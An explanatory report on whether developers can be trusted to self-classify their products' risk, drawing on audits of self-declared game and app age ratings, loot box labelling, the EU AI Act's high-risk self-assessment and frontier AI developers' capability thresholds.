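# Can developers be trusted to classify the risk of their own AI systems?

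## What does it mean to let developers classify their own products?

In self-classification, the maker of a product decides, by its own answers or judgement, which legal or published class the product falls in. The classes are usually risk tiers, each with heavier duties or restrictions than the one below. Game developers have rated their own products this way for more than a decade, and ratings boards, which set age-rating standards and assign or check ratings, have audited the results. Companies that sell AI systems in the European Union will soon have to decide whether their systems count as "high-risk", and the companies that train the most capable AI models already judge how dangerous those models are.

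Self-classification has three steps. First, the developer states facts about the product, such as that a game shows blood, that software ranks job applicants, or that a model broke into a test network. Second, a rule or somebody's judgement assigns the product to a tier based on those facts. Third, the tier determines which duties or restrictions apply, such as an age limit on sales or a requirement to add safeguards before release. The developer always supplies the facts, but control of the other two steps varies considerably between schemes.

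### Three settings

Developers usually classify games and apps for online stores by filling out a questionnaire from the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which ratings boards for North America, Germany, Europe, Australia and Brazil created together. According to IARC, the developer answers questions about the content before publication, the system assigns a rating for each region, the store displays it, and the boards monitor the ratings and correct mistakes. The same answers can produce a PG in Australia and a 12 in Europe. The developer doesn't choose the rating, because the boards have already set the rules that turn answers into ratings.

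The EU AI Act, the European Union's general AI law, places its heavier duties on high-risk systems. A system is high-risk because of its intended use, such as sorting job applications or controlling a safety function in a machine. The developer, whom the Act calls the provider, states the intended use and determines whether it makes the system high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call this a self-assessment, which market surveillance authorities (the regulators that police products on sale) supervise. Under *Article 6* of the Act, a provider may also conclude that a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses poses no significant risk, but it must document its reasoning and register the system. These rules do not apply yet. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October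 2026, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy, or a law, requires stronger safeguards. The evaluation group METR listed twelve companies that had published such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, a model the company had not yet released, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattack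 ability. After reaching that view on 7 August 2026, the company began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, and it kept many Astra workloads paused until it could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI wrote the thresholds, weighed the evidence and chose the safeguards.

### Why regulators accept it

The most obvious reason to let developers classify their own products is volume. Australia's Classification Board made 3,667 commercial decisions in 2014–15, of which 514 concerned computer games. Hundreds of thousands of games were available online at the time, and developers had submitted few if any of them for classification. These figures come from the Australian Department of Communications and the Arts' *Evaluation of the IARC pilot* (2016), a review of a twelve-month trial of the questionnaire. The questionnaire produced 496,311 decisions during the trial. At 514 games a year,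 the Board would have needed more than 900 years to make as many. Without self-classification, these games would in practice have gone unclassified. IARC now counts more than 19 million rated games and apps from over 3 million developers.

Cost and speed are also reasons to let developers classify their own games. The Department of Communications and the Arts feared that the expense of sending every unclassified online game through the Board would threaten small developers and drive some of them out of the Australian market. The questionnaire is free for developers and returns a rating as soon as they finish it.

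Developers also know their products better than an outsider can. A board's tester sees only what turns up in a session of play, while the developer knows every scene. The gap is wider in AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many facts about a frontier model's safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, and they would not rely on governments alone for that expertise. European lawmakers reasoned similarly about a related decision, whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. *Recital 125* leaves that assessment mostly to providers, at least in an initial phase, on the grounds that professional certifiers' current experience is in product safety and the risks of AI are different in nature.

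Self-classification makes the regulator depend on a developer that may lose money if its product lands in a high risk tier. Brundage and colleagues, who want independent auditors to verify developers' safety claims, write that companies "grading their own homework" have a checkered record in many industries. Even an honest developer can put a product in too low a tier. The duties of the proper tier then never begin, and those duties often include the tests and records that would have exposed the mistake.

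### Where errors come from

Some classification errors start with wrong or missing facts about the product. In the Australian trial, the developer of a game called *Whack a Mole* declared blood and gore that the auditor could not find. Other developers declared blood and gore because of a few visible spots of blood. The Department of Communications and the Arts also found content that developers could hardly have declared, because many games carried advertisements for other games that changed from one session to the next. An advertisement for simulated gambling was enough to raise a game suitable for everyone to an M, two ratings higher.

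The facts that determine an AI system's risk class can be hard to establish. Under the AI Act, the central fact is the system's intended purpose, which the provider describes. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission says that ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service will not keep a system out of the high-risk class if the marketing promotes those uses. For a frontier developer, the relevant facts are largely test results, and a test can miss an ability that the model has.

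A developer can report the facts accurately and still arrive at the wrong tier. The Australian auditors traced some wrong ratings to the questionnaire's programming, which sometimes turned accurate answers into unexpected results and was too coarse for borderline games. The AI Act leaves more to judgement. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a provider that wants to take a listed system out of the high-risk class has to assess the concrete probability of significant harm to individuals. Two careful companies could assess the same system and disagree. Official ratings can be disputed too, and members of the Australian Board reach many of their own decisions by compromise or majority vote rather than unanimously. An "error" in a self-declared rating therefore means a difference from what the authority would have decided, and near a boundary that difference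 may matter little.

At the last step, the tier is right, but problems can arise afterward. A store may fail to enforce an age limit, or a company may release a model before the safeguards are ready. The product may also change after its maker has classified it, which can make the tier outdated within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading that quickly because AI systems change so often.

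Under-classification places a product in a lower tier than the standard requires, and over-classification places it in a higher one. In the Australian trial, for example, the questionnaire gave *Sherlock Criminal Case 1* a "Refused Classification", which keeps a game off the Australian market, but the Board reviewed the game and rated it PG. Over-classification burdens developers and keeps harmless products from their customers, and if it happens often enough, people stop taking the high tiers seriously. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, also narrowed one definition because the old wording risked extending the high-risk class further than the risks justified. Under-classification harms the people whom the missing safeguards would have protected. An error rate of one in five is tolerable if nearly all the errors are too strict but alarming if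 they are too lenient, so a single accuracy figure that combines both kinds is a poor measure of safety.

Wrong classifications also differ in intent, because a developer may misread a question or understand it and lie. An auditor who compares the answers with the product sees the same mismatch either way. The officer who ran the Australian audits tried to ask developers why they had answered as they did, but got few replies and never established why some had declared content that their products did not contain. The direction of the errors offers only a clue to intent. Deliberate misstatements should lean towards the tier that benefits the developer, but honest developers can also err upwards from anxiety or downwards from optimism.

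### Random audits and targeted checks

To estimate how often developers get the tier wrong across all products, including the many that nobody ever examines, an authority needs a random audit, which checks products drawn by chance. Most checks are targeted, meaning that the authority examines a product because it already suspects an error. Germany's ratings board, USK, monitors questionnaire ratings regularly and may also review one after a complaint. Targeted checks are useful too, but the error rate they find applies only to products that were already under suspicion.

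Suppose an online store sells 10,000 games, and 500 of them, or 5 percent, carry a rating that is too low. If the board plays 200 games chosen at random, it will find about ten with too low a rating, give or take six, and can fairly conclude that the error rate across the store is close to 5 percent. Now suppose the board instead plays 200 games that parents have complained about. Parents complain mostly when something has shocked them, so 80 of these games turn out to have too low a rating, an error rate of 40 percent, which is eight times the true rate.

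The board cannot calculate the store's overall error rate from the 40 percent, because it does not know how many badly rated games drew no complaint. The 80 might be the only ones in the store, which would make the error rate 0.8 percent, or there might be 3,000 more, which would put it above 30 percent. The complaints could look the same in both cases. The targeted check shows only that at least 80 of the store's ratings were wrong.

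The Department of Communications and the Arts based its accuracy figure on 432 random audits. It also ran targeted audits of well-known games and of games that had drawn complaints, been referred by ministers, or been put forward by their developers for a second look. It used these targeted audits to learn how the questionnaire went wrong, but left them out of the accuracy figure.

The department drew roughly equal numbers of games from each rating, because a simple random sample could include too few games with a rare rating to judge how well that rating works. If one game in a hundred is rated adults-only, a simple random sample of 432 will contain about four of them. The department then weighted the results by each rating's share of all decisions. Suppose 99 percent of a store's games are rated "general" and 1 percent "adult", and that 10 percent of the general ratings and half of the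 adult ratings are wrong. The simple average of the two error rates is 30 percent, but the weighted average, which is the share of all the store's ratings that are wrong, is 10.4 percent.

### Two questions about trust

The question of whether a developer can be trusted to classify its own product combines two questions that need separate answers: whether it knows the right tier, and whether it has reason to state it.

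A well-intentioned developer can still misclassify a product through lack of knowledge. The maker of a game knows whether it contains blood, but may not know how an Australian board grades blood. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of how practitioners apply the AI Act's risk classes, builds on earlier analyses that found the classification logic complex enough to need specialist expertise, which a small software firm may well lack. Frontier developers have plenty of experts, but they may not know what their own models can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the general point that disclosure by developers is only as useful as the information they hold.

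A developer can also know the right tier and have a strong incentive to name another. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, outside evaluators are valuable here because they lack commercial and contractual ties to the developer. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld an unwelcome finding.

Clearer questions, worked examples and a helpdesk improve a developer's knowledge, but they don't help if the company prefers the wrong answer. Audits and penalties give it a reason to be accurate, though they can't make it see a danger that its tests missed. Knowledge and motive are also linked, because a developer decides how hard to look for dangers. If a high tier would delay a release, the company has some reason not to run the test that might put the model there, and it can then truthfully report that it found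 nothing.

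## How are self-declared age ratings produced, and how often are they wrong?

The developer of the game *Train War Sniper 3D* declared a high level of blood and gore in the IARC questionnaire, so the questionnaire's software rated it R 18+, Australia's adults-only rating, with a warning of "High Impact Violence, Blood and Gore". When the Australian Classification Board examined the game, it found only moderate violence and changed the rating to M, two steps lower. The Department of Communications and the Arts described the case in its review of the Australian trial.

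### From answers to ratings

The questionnaire that Google Play and other stores use is multiple choice. Its questions cover the content that ratings boards consider (in Australia, violence, sex, nudity, drug use, language and themes) and features such as simulated gambling and contact between players. The developer has to judge whether the content is present and how strong it is. Google Play translates the questionnaire into several languages, and the help text includes screenshots of content at different levels.

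Software then applies each board's rules to the same answers. For Australia, it picks one of six classifications, from G (general) up to Refused Classification, and adds a line of consumer advice, such as "mild violence" for a PG game. IARC also attaches notices about in-game purchases, contact with other users, location sharing and internet access. The developer receives a certificate number that it can use at other IARC stores without answering the questions again, so a mistaken answer can carry over to those stores.

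No ratings board looks at a game before its rating appears. The first rating of *Train War Sniper 3D* therefore depended on what its developer, who had no training in Australian standards, understood by a "high" level of gore. A developer that disagrees with its rating can ask any of the boards to check it for free. A board that corrects a rating in its own region can alert the other boards, which may adopt the correction without doing their own audit.

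### Apple's questionnaire

Apple has its own questionnaire for the App Store, in which developers report how often each type of content appears and answer yes or no for gambling and a few other features. Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* lists a minimum age for each answer, and the highest one determines the rating. For example, infrequent realistic violence leads to 13+, and frequent realistic violence to 18+. An app with prolonged graphic or sadistic violence gets no rating, which keeps it off the App Store.

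According to Apple's *Set an app age rating*, a developer can raise a rating it considers too low, and must do so if its own terms of use set a higher minimum age. The form has no option to lower the rating, so a developer that finds it too strict has to change its answers.

Apple has replaced its four age ratings for apps (4+, 9+, 12+ and 17+) with five (4+, 9+, 13+, 16+ and 18+). It made the change in July 2025, according to PPC Land, an advertising trade site. Apple converted existing ratings automatically, and its *Upcoming Requirements* gave developers until 31 January 2026 to answer new questions if they wanted to keep updating their apps. 9to5Mac reported that these questions cover in-app controls, capabilities, medical or wellness topics and violent themes. Apple also told developers to include AI assistants and chatbots when they estimate how often sensitive content appears. This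 means chatbot developers have to predict what users will get the chatbot to write, rather than count violent scenes as they could in an ordinary game.

In July 2026 Apple added questions about social media features, and an app with a social feed is now rated at least 13+. Developers have had to answer the questions since September, 9to5Mac reported. Apple has also retired two old answers, "infrequent or mild" and "frequent or intense", according to *Age Ratings*, its reference for programmers. Developers had to guess which one to choose for a scene that was rare but intense. The new questions may produce better answers, but PPC Land points out that Apple now has developers declare more without verifying what they declare.

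### Android against Apple in 2012

Before Google Play adopted the IARC questionnaire, Android developers picked one of four maturity levels, from "Everyone" to "High Maturity". Google checked the choice only if a number of users complained. Apple already asked developers about specific content, and under its guidelines, reviewers corrected unsuitable ratings before an app went on sale. *Is This App Safe for Children?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2013) treated Apple's ratings as correct and compared the Android developers' choices with them.

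Researchers collected 5,059 Android games in autumn 2012 and found 1,464 of them on Apple's store as well. A program matched the names, and the researchers then compared descriptions, developers, icons and screenshots. The Android rating was higher than Apple's for 265 games (18.1 percent), lower for 142 (9.7 percent), and the same for the other 72 percent. Most of the differing ratings were one level apart, but 50 of the higher Android ratings and 36 of the lower ones differed from Apple's by at least two levels.

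The 9.7 percent makes low ratings look rarer than they were among games with something to declare. Apple had given 1,049 of the 1,464 games its lowest rating, and an Android rating could not go below that. Of the remaining 415 games, 34 percent had a lower rating on Android. The share was highest among games with mild content:

| Apple's rating | Games | Lower rating on Android | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
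| 9+ | 155 | 76 | 49% |
| 12+ | 229 | 60 | 26% |
| 17+ | 31 | 6 | 19% |

Games rated one level too low often contained cartoon violence or suggestive themes. Those rated two levels too low mostly involved alcohol, tobacco, drugs or gambling. On Android, 35 games rated 12+ on Apple's store were rated suitable for everyone.

All of this assumes that Apple was right. Chen and colleagues worked out Apple's actual rules from the reasons it listed for each rating, and found them looser than its published policy. For instance, the policy called for 17+ if a game referred to alcohol, tobacco or drugs at all, but Apple gave games with occasional references a 12+. It was also lenient towards frequent strong language and frequent horror. Chen and colleagues judged Android ratings by Apple's practice, so they would count "Medium Maturity" as correct for a game with a few references to alcohol, even though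 that rating was too low under Apple's published policy.

Differences between the two stores' rules also affected the count of high ratings. For example, Android's policy was stricter about simulated gambling. Chen and colleagues tried to exclude such cases, but still cited the gambling rules as one reason many Android games had the higher rating. Another weakness is that both ratings began with statements by the same developer. If a developer hid something from both stores, the ratings would have matched unless Apple's reviewers noticed.

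For the 3,595 games that were missing from Apple's store, Chen and colleagues trained a program to predict the rating from descriptions and user reviews. They concluded that about 20 percent of Android apps were rated too high and 10 percent too low. Because the program learned from Apple's ratings, its predictions would repeat any errors in them.

### The Australian trial

The Department of Communications and the Arts had a better standard for its random audits, because it could compare the questionnaire's ratings with the Classification Board's own decisions. The trial ran from July 2015 to June 2016. For each audit, an officer downloaded the game, played it and recommended a rating, which the Board's director accepted or changed. After weighting, the questionnaire's rating matched the Board's about 81 percent of the time. If that rate held for all 496,311 decisions, the Board would have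 disagreed with roughly 94,000 of them.

The estimate is less precise than one would expect from 432 audits, because only about 86 of them covered each of the five ratings. Most games in the stores were probably rated G. If so, the overall figure depends mainly on the 86 or so audits of G games and could be off by about eight percentage points in either direction.

The 81 percent also covers only the rating, not the consumer advice that goes with it. The Board changed the advice in about two thirds of the random audits where it agreed with the rating. Few of the original warnings were badly misleading, and most of the changes were refinements the software could not make. Even so, the rating and the advice were both right in no more than about a third of the audits.

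When developers misjudged their own content, they usually overstated it. The department noted that developers had answered conservatively in almost all its examples, and that the questionnaire generally rated high-impact content more strictly than the Board did. The department found only three cases where a developer left out content that would have raised the rating. It had considered such omissions one of the main risks before the trial, and it called the low number "an excellent outcome".

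Finding only three omissions is encouraging, but it does not give a rate for the stores as a whole. If all three were among the roughly 86 G games, and nearly every game in the stores were rated G, the overall omission rate would be more than 3 percent. Play-testing also tends to miss omissions. An auditor who never reaches a violent scene late in a game will accept the rating if the developer didn't declare the scene, and will conclude that the developer declared something that isn't there if they did. Incomplete play-throughs therefore make developers look more cautious than they are.

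G is the lowest rating, so a G rating can only be wrong by being too low. The Board moved most of these G games up because of an advertisement for another game, which it had to count but the questionnaire could not take into account. If most games in the stores were rated G, cases like these could make up a large part of the 19 percent. The stores could then have contained many ratings that were too low even though developers were cautious about their own content.

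Targeted audits also found ratings that were too strict. The Board lowered the popular game *Clash of Clans* from M to PG. In January 2016, newspapers reported that the game *Survival Island: Australia Story* involved killing Indigenous Australians. Its questionnaire rating was MA 15+, and Google removed it before the auditors could get a copy. The auditors instead checked 29 other games by the same developer, lowering the ratings of five and raising none.

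During the trial, the public made only five complaints and developers asked for 13 rating checks. These low numbers are weak evidence that the ratings were accurate, because only 19 percent of the people in the department's survey had heard of the questionnaire. The department read the numbers as a sign of satisfaction.

### Searching for low ratings with a classifier

Playing hundreds of games takes a long time, so researchers have tried to find suspicious ratings automatically. Denipitiyage, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Content Rating Violations in Android Applications*, trained a classifier to predict a game's Australian rating from its icon, screenshots and description. They trained it on data collected from Google Play in 2023 for about 20,000 mostly popular games, whose declared ratings they assumed to be fairly reliable. Its predictions matched the declared ratings 53.1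 percent of the time.

Given the classifier's accuracy, a mismatch between its prediction and the developer's rating is weak evidence that the rating is wrong. In one case, the developer had given simulated gambling as a reason for the game's M rating, but the store page showed no gambling, so the classifier predicted a G. The researchers could not tell from the page which rating was right.

They therefore used the classifier to decide which games to examine by hand, and looked at 350 of the games for which it had predicted a rating at least two levels above the declared one. They judged 62, or 17.7 percent, to be likely violations, including a gambling game called *Liar's Dice VIP* with a G rating and *Drug Mafia 3d Weed* with a PG. By the time they wrote the paper, 14 of the 62 had disappeared from the store and 20 had received a higher rating. Those 20 are the best support for the researchers'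 judgement, since somebody with the power to change the rating had evidently reached a similar conclusion.

Denipitiyage and colleagues also checked which of 15,985 games were still on Google Play nine months after first collecting the data. Of the games the classifier had flagged as rated too low, 45.7 percent were gone, compared with 29.1 percent of the games whose rating matched its prediction. Among apps with Google's "Teacher Approved" badge, which they examined separately, the gap was smaller, at 34.5 percent against 27.4 percent. The researchers treat removal as a sign that an app may have broken Google's policies.

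Removal is a loose proxy for a wrong rating, because developers withdraw games themselves and Google can remove a game for reasons unrelated to its age rating. Of the games whose declared rating was higher than the classifier predicted, 39.1 percent had also disappeared. If games were disappearing mainly because their ratings were too low, these games should have disappeared about as often as those whose ratings matched the prediction. Perhaps games with unusual store pages are more likely to disappear.

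These numbers don't show what share of games on Google Play have too low an age rating. The 17.7 percent applies only to games that the classifier marked as highly suspicious. The 62 cases are about 0.6 percent of the roughly 10,000 games in the test set, which is a minimum because the researchers did not hand-check the rest of the set for low ratings. The classifier would probably have missed a violent game with an innocent-looking store page. The test set also doesn't represent the whole store, because the researchers chose popular games and then added extra ones with high ratings.

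### When regions disagree

The same app can have different age ratings in different countries. *Not Seen, Not Heard in the Digital World!* (Sun, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared the ratings of 9,453 apps on Google Play's pages for Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. All the apps were made for children or included them in the target audience. The researchers called two ratings inconsistent if their age groups did not overlap, for example a European 12, which they took to mean ages 12 to 15, and a German 16, which they took to mean 16 and 17. By this measure, 19.25 percent of the apps had inconsistent ratings.

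All the IARC ratings come from the same answers, so they differ because the boards' rules differ, or because one board has corrected a rating and another has not. These differences therefore don't imply an error rate of about one in five. Sun and colleagues suspected that differing rules explained many of the large gaps, and IARC intends its ratings to reflect local norms.

Apple publishes its rules, which makes the effect easy to see. These are the ratings that Apple currently assigns to the same four answers in different places:

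| Developer's answer | Most regions | Australia | Brazil | South Korea | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media features | 13+ | 13+ | 16 | 15+ | 16+ |
| Infrequent simulated gambling | 13+ | R 18+ | 12 | 12+ | 16+ |
| Frequent mature or suggestive themes | 16+ | 16+ | 18 | 12+ | 16+ |
| Frequent realistic violence | 18+ | 18+ | 18 | 19+ | 18+ |

An app with frequent suggestive themes is open to 12-year-olds in South Korea and restricted to adults in Brazil. Both ratings are correct if the developer has described the app accurately.

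Some disagreements between regional ratings point to a mistake. Sun and colleagues describe a plant identification app with more than a million installs that was rated 3 under the European system, 12 in Germany and 17 in the United States. The only explanation on the store page was "Drug use", but the only mention of drugs they found in the app concerned plant diseases. The developer may have taken a question about drugs too literally. A board that compared ratings across regions could find such cases quickly, although it would also flag many apps with nothing wrong.

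### Campaign groups and AI companion apps

Campaign groups usually look for apps with too low an age rating where they expect to find them. Engadget's *Inappropriate apps rated as safe for young children are prevalent* covers a report by two American child safety groups, Heat Initiative and ParentsTogether Action. Working with a researcher, the groups reviewed about 800 App Store apps, as many as they could in 24 hours. They concentrated on apps rated 4+, 9+ or 12+ in categories they considered risky, such as chat, beauty and diet. They found more than 200 apps with content or features they considered unsuitable for the rating.

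The one-quarter figure comes from a search of risky categories, so it is weak evidence about the App Store as a whole, and the groups may be stricter than Apple about what suits a child. Another of their findings doesn't depend on their own standards. Engadget reported that nearly all the apps they reviewed in the category of unfiltered internet access were rated 4+. Apple's older rules required a 17+ rating for any app with unrestricted web access, so if those apps really allowed open browsing, they had the lowest rating when Apple required the highest.

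IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reports that the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, followed search suggestions in Apple's and Google's app stores to find "nudify" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs. Of the apps it found, 31 were rated suitable for minors. After the group and Bloomberg News contacted the companies, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven. In the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, a Google spokesperson says that IARC, not Google, sets the age ratings on the Play Store. IARC relies on the developer's answers, so the maker of a nudify app supplies the information used to decide whether children can see it.

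The largest recent count covers AI companions, chatbots that play a lasting character such as a friend or girlfriend. Deepsee.io, a firm that assesses the quality of advertising space, collected store data on 4,346 of these apps and published its results in July 2026. PPC Land reported that 60 percent were rated as suitable for minors, meaning Teen or lower on Google Play and 12+ or lower on the App Store. On the App Store, more than a third were rated 4+, the lowest rating, including *AI Boyfriend Chat - Husby* and *ChatBot My Virtual Girlfriend*.

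Deepsee.io tried to cover a category of app instead of looking for bad examples, so its sample is broader than the campaign groups' samples. But the 60 percent is not an error rate either, because it comes from store listings, and a companion that refuses romantic or sexual conversation might deserve a low rating. Low ratings are harder to defend for apps sold as virtual girlfriends, since Apple's current definitions require 18+ for any virtual companion that engages the user in sexual or romantic content. Deepsee.io also has a commercial interest, because it flags companion apps to advertisers as high-risk.

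The firm found 306 companion apps that were on both stores. Of these, 106 were open to minors on Google Play but rated 17+ on the App Store, while the reverse was true of only four. Character.AI, one of the largest, was rated Teen on Google Play and 17+ on the App Store. In 2012, Chen and colleagues found the opposite pattern among games, with the Android rating more often the higher one.

Differences between the rating scales may explain some of the gap. Apple's old scale had nothing between 12+ and 17+, so a developer that considered its app right for 15-year-olds could reasonably choose 17+ on Apple's store and Teen on the other. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Reviewing the Enforcement of App Age Ratings* lists the same pair of ratings for YouTube, though it gives only a few chosen examples and no overall count. Some of the 106 companion apps may therefore have had a defensible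 rating on both stores.

On the App Store, 132 companion apps had moved to a lower rating and 120 to a higher one. Of those 132, 57 had dropped from the highest rating, 17+, to the lowest, 4+. On Google Play, most of the 56 changes were to a higher rating, but *Replika*, with 10 million downloads, went from Mature 17+ to Teen. PPC Land concludes that self-declared ratings follow developers' incentives instead of the apps' content. The store data cannot establish that, because a developer may have added filters or removed features before changing the rating. Still, the 57 apps that dropped from 17+ to 4+ would be a good place for Apple to begin a targeted check.

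### Why developers give wrong answers

Some developers appear to have mistaken age ratings for a measure of difficulty, and so rated harmless games too high. Chen and colleagues found a chess game rated "Medium Maturity" and suggested that its developer thought children under 12 would be unable to play chess. They saw the same pattern in many puzzle games, and in games about applying make-up, baking cakes, looking after pets and running a business.

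Other developers understood the purpose of the rating but not its terms. They had to decide whether hunting, racing or firing a cannon counted as violence, and whether the word "boyfriend" or a nightclub made a game suggestive. Chen and colleagues found that developers who were unsure tended to choose the higher rating. The Australian auditors noticed similar confusion over blood and gore, and suspected that language and culture made it worse, since a developer may be reading the questions in translation and ideas of strong violence or nudity differ between countries. The Department of Communications and the Arts planned to clarify the questions and help text and to correct faults in the programmed rules.

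There is less evidence that developers understate ratings deliberately. Chen and colleagues found that developers whose websites scored lower for trustworthiness on a public reputation service were somewhat more likely to rate their apps too low. They suggested that developers with little regard for privacy did this to reach more users and collect more data. But they found only weak correlations and described the analysis as preliminary.

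Chen and colleagues also found that free apps were more likely than paid ones to have too high a rating, especially if they were available only on Android. Free apps make most of their money from advertising, and the researchers suggested that some developers might use a mature rating to attract attention. An auditor who compared such a developer's answers with the app would find that it lacked some of the declared content, and would probably assume the developer was being cautious.

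## What happens when an accurate declaration would cost the developer money?

Developers in the Australian trial mostly overstated their games' content, but few had much to lose by declaring that a game contained some blood. Loot boxes are a harder test, because developers earn money from them. A loot box is an in-game purchase with random contents, such as a pack of football players or a chance at a rare character. Players pay with real money or with game currency they have bought. *What are the odds?* (Xiao, Henderson and Newall, 2023) describes a £2.50 loot box containing a reward that turns up once in 125,000 purchases.

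In April 2020 two ratings boards, the ESRB in North America and PEGI in most of Europe, announced the warning label "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)" for games with loot boxes. IARC later added the label to its questionnaire for online stores, and the developer's answer determines whether a game gets it. Until 2026 the label had no effect on the age rating, so even a game for small children could carry it. Until then, a developer who answered truthfully lost only the players and parents whom the warning put off.

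In *Beneath the label*, Xiao (2023) tested whether games with loot boxes had the label, first by comparing the two boards' decisions and then by playing games from Google Play.

### Labels from two boards

Boards can reasonably disagree about how much violence suits a 12-year-old, but whether a game sells random items is a matter of fact, so Xiao expected the ESRB and PEGI to label the same games. By September 2022, at least one board had labelled 74 games as selling random items. Both boards had rated 66 of these, but only 26 had both labels. Of the other 40 (60.6 percent of the 66), 35 lacked the ESRB's label and five lacked PEGI's.

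The boards explained the disagreements to Xiao, and most of them did not involve an oversight:

| Why only one board had labelled the game | Games |
|---|---|
| The boards first rated it before the label existed | 30 |
| It probably had no loot boxes, so the one label was wrong | 4 |
| The developer had blocked its loot boxes in Europe | 1 |
| A board had a fair chance to add the label and didn't | 5 |

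Leaving out the first 35 games gives five failures among 31, or 16.1 percent, which Xiao considers the fairer figure. With so few games, one case changes the rate by about three percentage points.

Most of the older games had only PEGI's label because PEGI writes to publishers twice a year and invites them to add it. Publishers had accepted for 29 of the 30 older games on Xiao's list. This figure isn't an acceptance rate, because a game whose publisher ignored PEGI would usually have no label from either board and so would not be on the list. Still, some publishers were willing to declare loot boxes when PEGI asked. The ESRB does not relabel older games, and it declined Xiao's suggestion to start.

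The ESRB was responsible for four of the five failures. In three cases it copied its earlier decision when rating a new edition of an older game, such as *Apex Legends*. It told Xiao that re-releases without relevant new content keep their first rating. PEGI admitted making the same kind of mistake with one game and promised to change its procedure. The fourth ESRB failure was *Genshin Impact*, one of the world's highest-grossing games, which makes its money from random draws for new characters. According to Xiao, its developer failed to submit the relevant information and the ESRB's reviewers also missed the loot boxes. The game went without the ESRB's label for more than two years.

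Some publishers instead declared too much. PEGI said the publisher of *UFC 4* had declared loot boxes out of caution, although both boards agreed the game had none.

The 16.1 percent figure measures how often one board missed loot boxes that the other had found. It is a poor measure of how often developers leave loot boxes out of their declarations, because a game whose developer conceals them from both boards may get no loot box label from either, and the comparison would then miss it.

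### Labels on Google Play

No board reviews a game before it appears on Google Play, so the loot box label depends on the developer. Xiao randomly selected 100 of 173 games in which earlier studies had found loot boxes. In January 2023, 29 of the 100 had the label. He played the other 71 for up to an hour each and found loot boxes in all of them.

This rate covers only games that had something to declare, most of them past best-sellers. Xiao suspected that less popular games would do worse, since fewer people scrutinize them.

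Xiao then sent IARC a list of 84 unlabelled games, the 71 plus 13 others. IARC accepted that three of them should have had the label. It said that Google Play had introduced the label only in February 2022 and that games submitted for rating before then did not need it. IARC had not publicised this exemption. It still added the label to 79 of the games and decided that the other five did not warrant it. Xiao conceded that one of the five, *Pokémon Go*, was debatable, but he had screenshots of obvious loot boxes in three others.

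By IARC's standard, the exemption accounts for nearly all the missing labels, and false answers account for very few. Xiao found the exemption hard to justify. All the older games had been updated since February 2022, and IARC could have required developers to answer the new question at any of those updates. An exempt game with loot boxes looks the same to a parent as a game without them.

The 29 games with the label were also older ones covered by the exemption, so their developers had declared loot boxes voluntarily. About three games in ten had the label. Xiao could not establish whether Google or IARC had told the other developers about it, so it is unclear how many of them chose not to declare.

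The evidence on newer games is thinner. With little effort, Xiao found 11 games released after February 2022 that apparently had loot boxes but no label. One was *Diablo Immortal*, whose loot boxes had already caused a public controversy. IARC replied that developers had submitted many of the 11 games before the cut-off. Outsiders cannot check this, but ten of the games soon had the label. Because Xiao was looking for unlabelled games, the 11 cases do not give an error rate.

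PEGI blamed the volume of games on Google Play and told Xiao that other stores did better. Xiao then examined the Epic, Nintendo, Sony and Microsoft stores in *Shopping around for loot box presence warning labels* and found compliance unsatisfactory there too. Xiao and Lund (2025) add in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* that some of the unlabelled games gained the label only after researchers asked for it.

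### Gains and penalties

Under the standard economic model of deterrence, which Gary Becker set out in 1968, a false declaration is profitable on average when the developer's gain is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. With a fine of €40,000 and a 5 percent chance of detection, for example, misstating is profitable on average for any developer that would gain more than €2,000.

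PEGI's fines provide one real value for F. In May 2023, PEGI fined Activision Blizzard €5,000 over *Diablo Immortal*, as Carter (2023) reported in *Activision Blizzard fined a staggering €5000 for Diablo Immortal loot boxes*. The publisher Plaion received the same fine over an edition of *Hunt: Showdown*. Neither company had told PEGI about the loot boxes when it submitted its game. PEGI can fine a publisher up to €500,000, so each fine was 1 percent of the maximum.

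If each extra player brings in €50 and PEGI catches every omission, a €5,000 fine equals the income from 100 players. If PEGI catches one omission in ten, the expected penalty falls to €500, the income from ten players. Even the maximum fine would then have an expected cost of only €50,000, the income from 1,000 players.

PC Gamer's *Activision Blizzard fined 0.00007% of one year's earnings* compared the fine with the company's 2022 revenue of $7.53 billion. At that rate, the company took in the amount of the fine every 22 seconds. But the model compares the fine with the extra money the company made by leaving out the label, which nobody has measured. That amount may be small, since experiments that Xiao cites found that consumers did not seem to understand the label.

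The model also assumes that developers know the right answer and weigh the consequences. Somebody at Blizzard evidently knew about the problem with *Diablo Immortal*, because the company had decided not to release the game in Belgium and the Netherlands, citing gambling regulation. But the person who filled in PEGI's form may still have made a mistake.

The only consequence Xiao reports for most of the games on his list is that they received the label. Google warns that it may remove or suspend an app whose developer misrepresents its content, which would hurt the developer far more than PEGI's fine, but the warning deters developers only if they expect Google to act on it. If they expect no penalty, the model predicts omissions even when the only gain is not having to redo a form, so a missing label is poor evidence that the developer meant to deceive.

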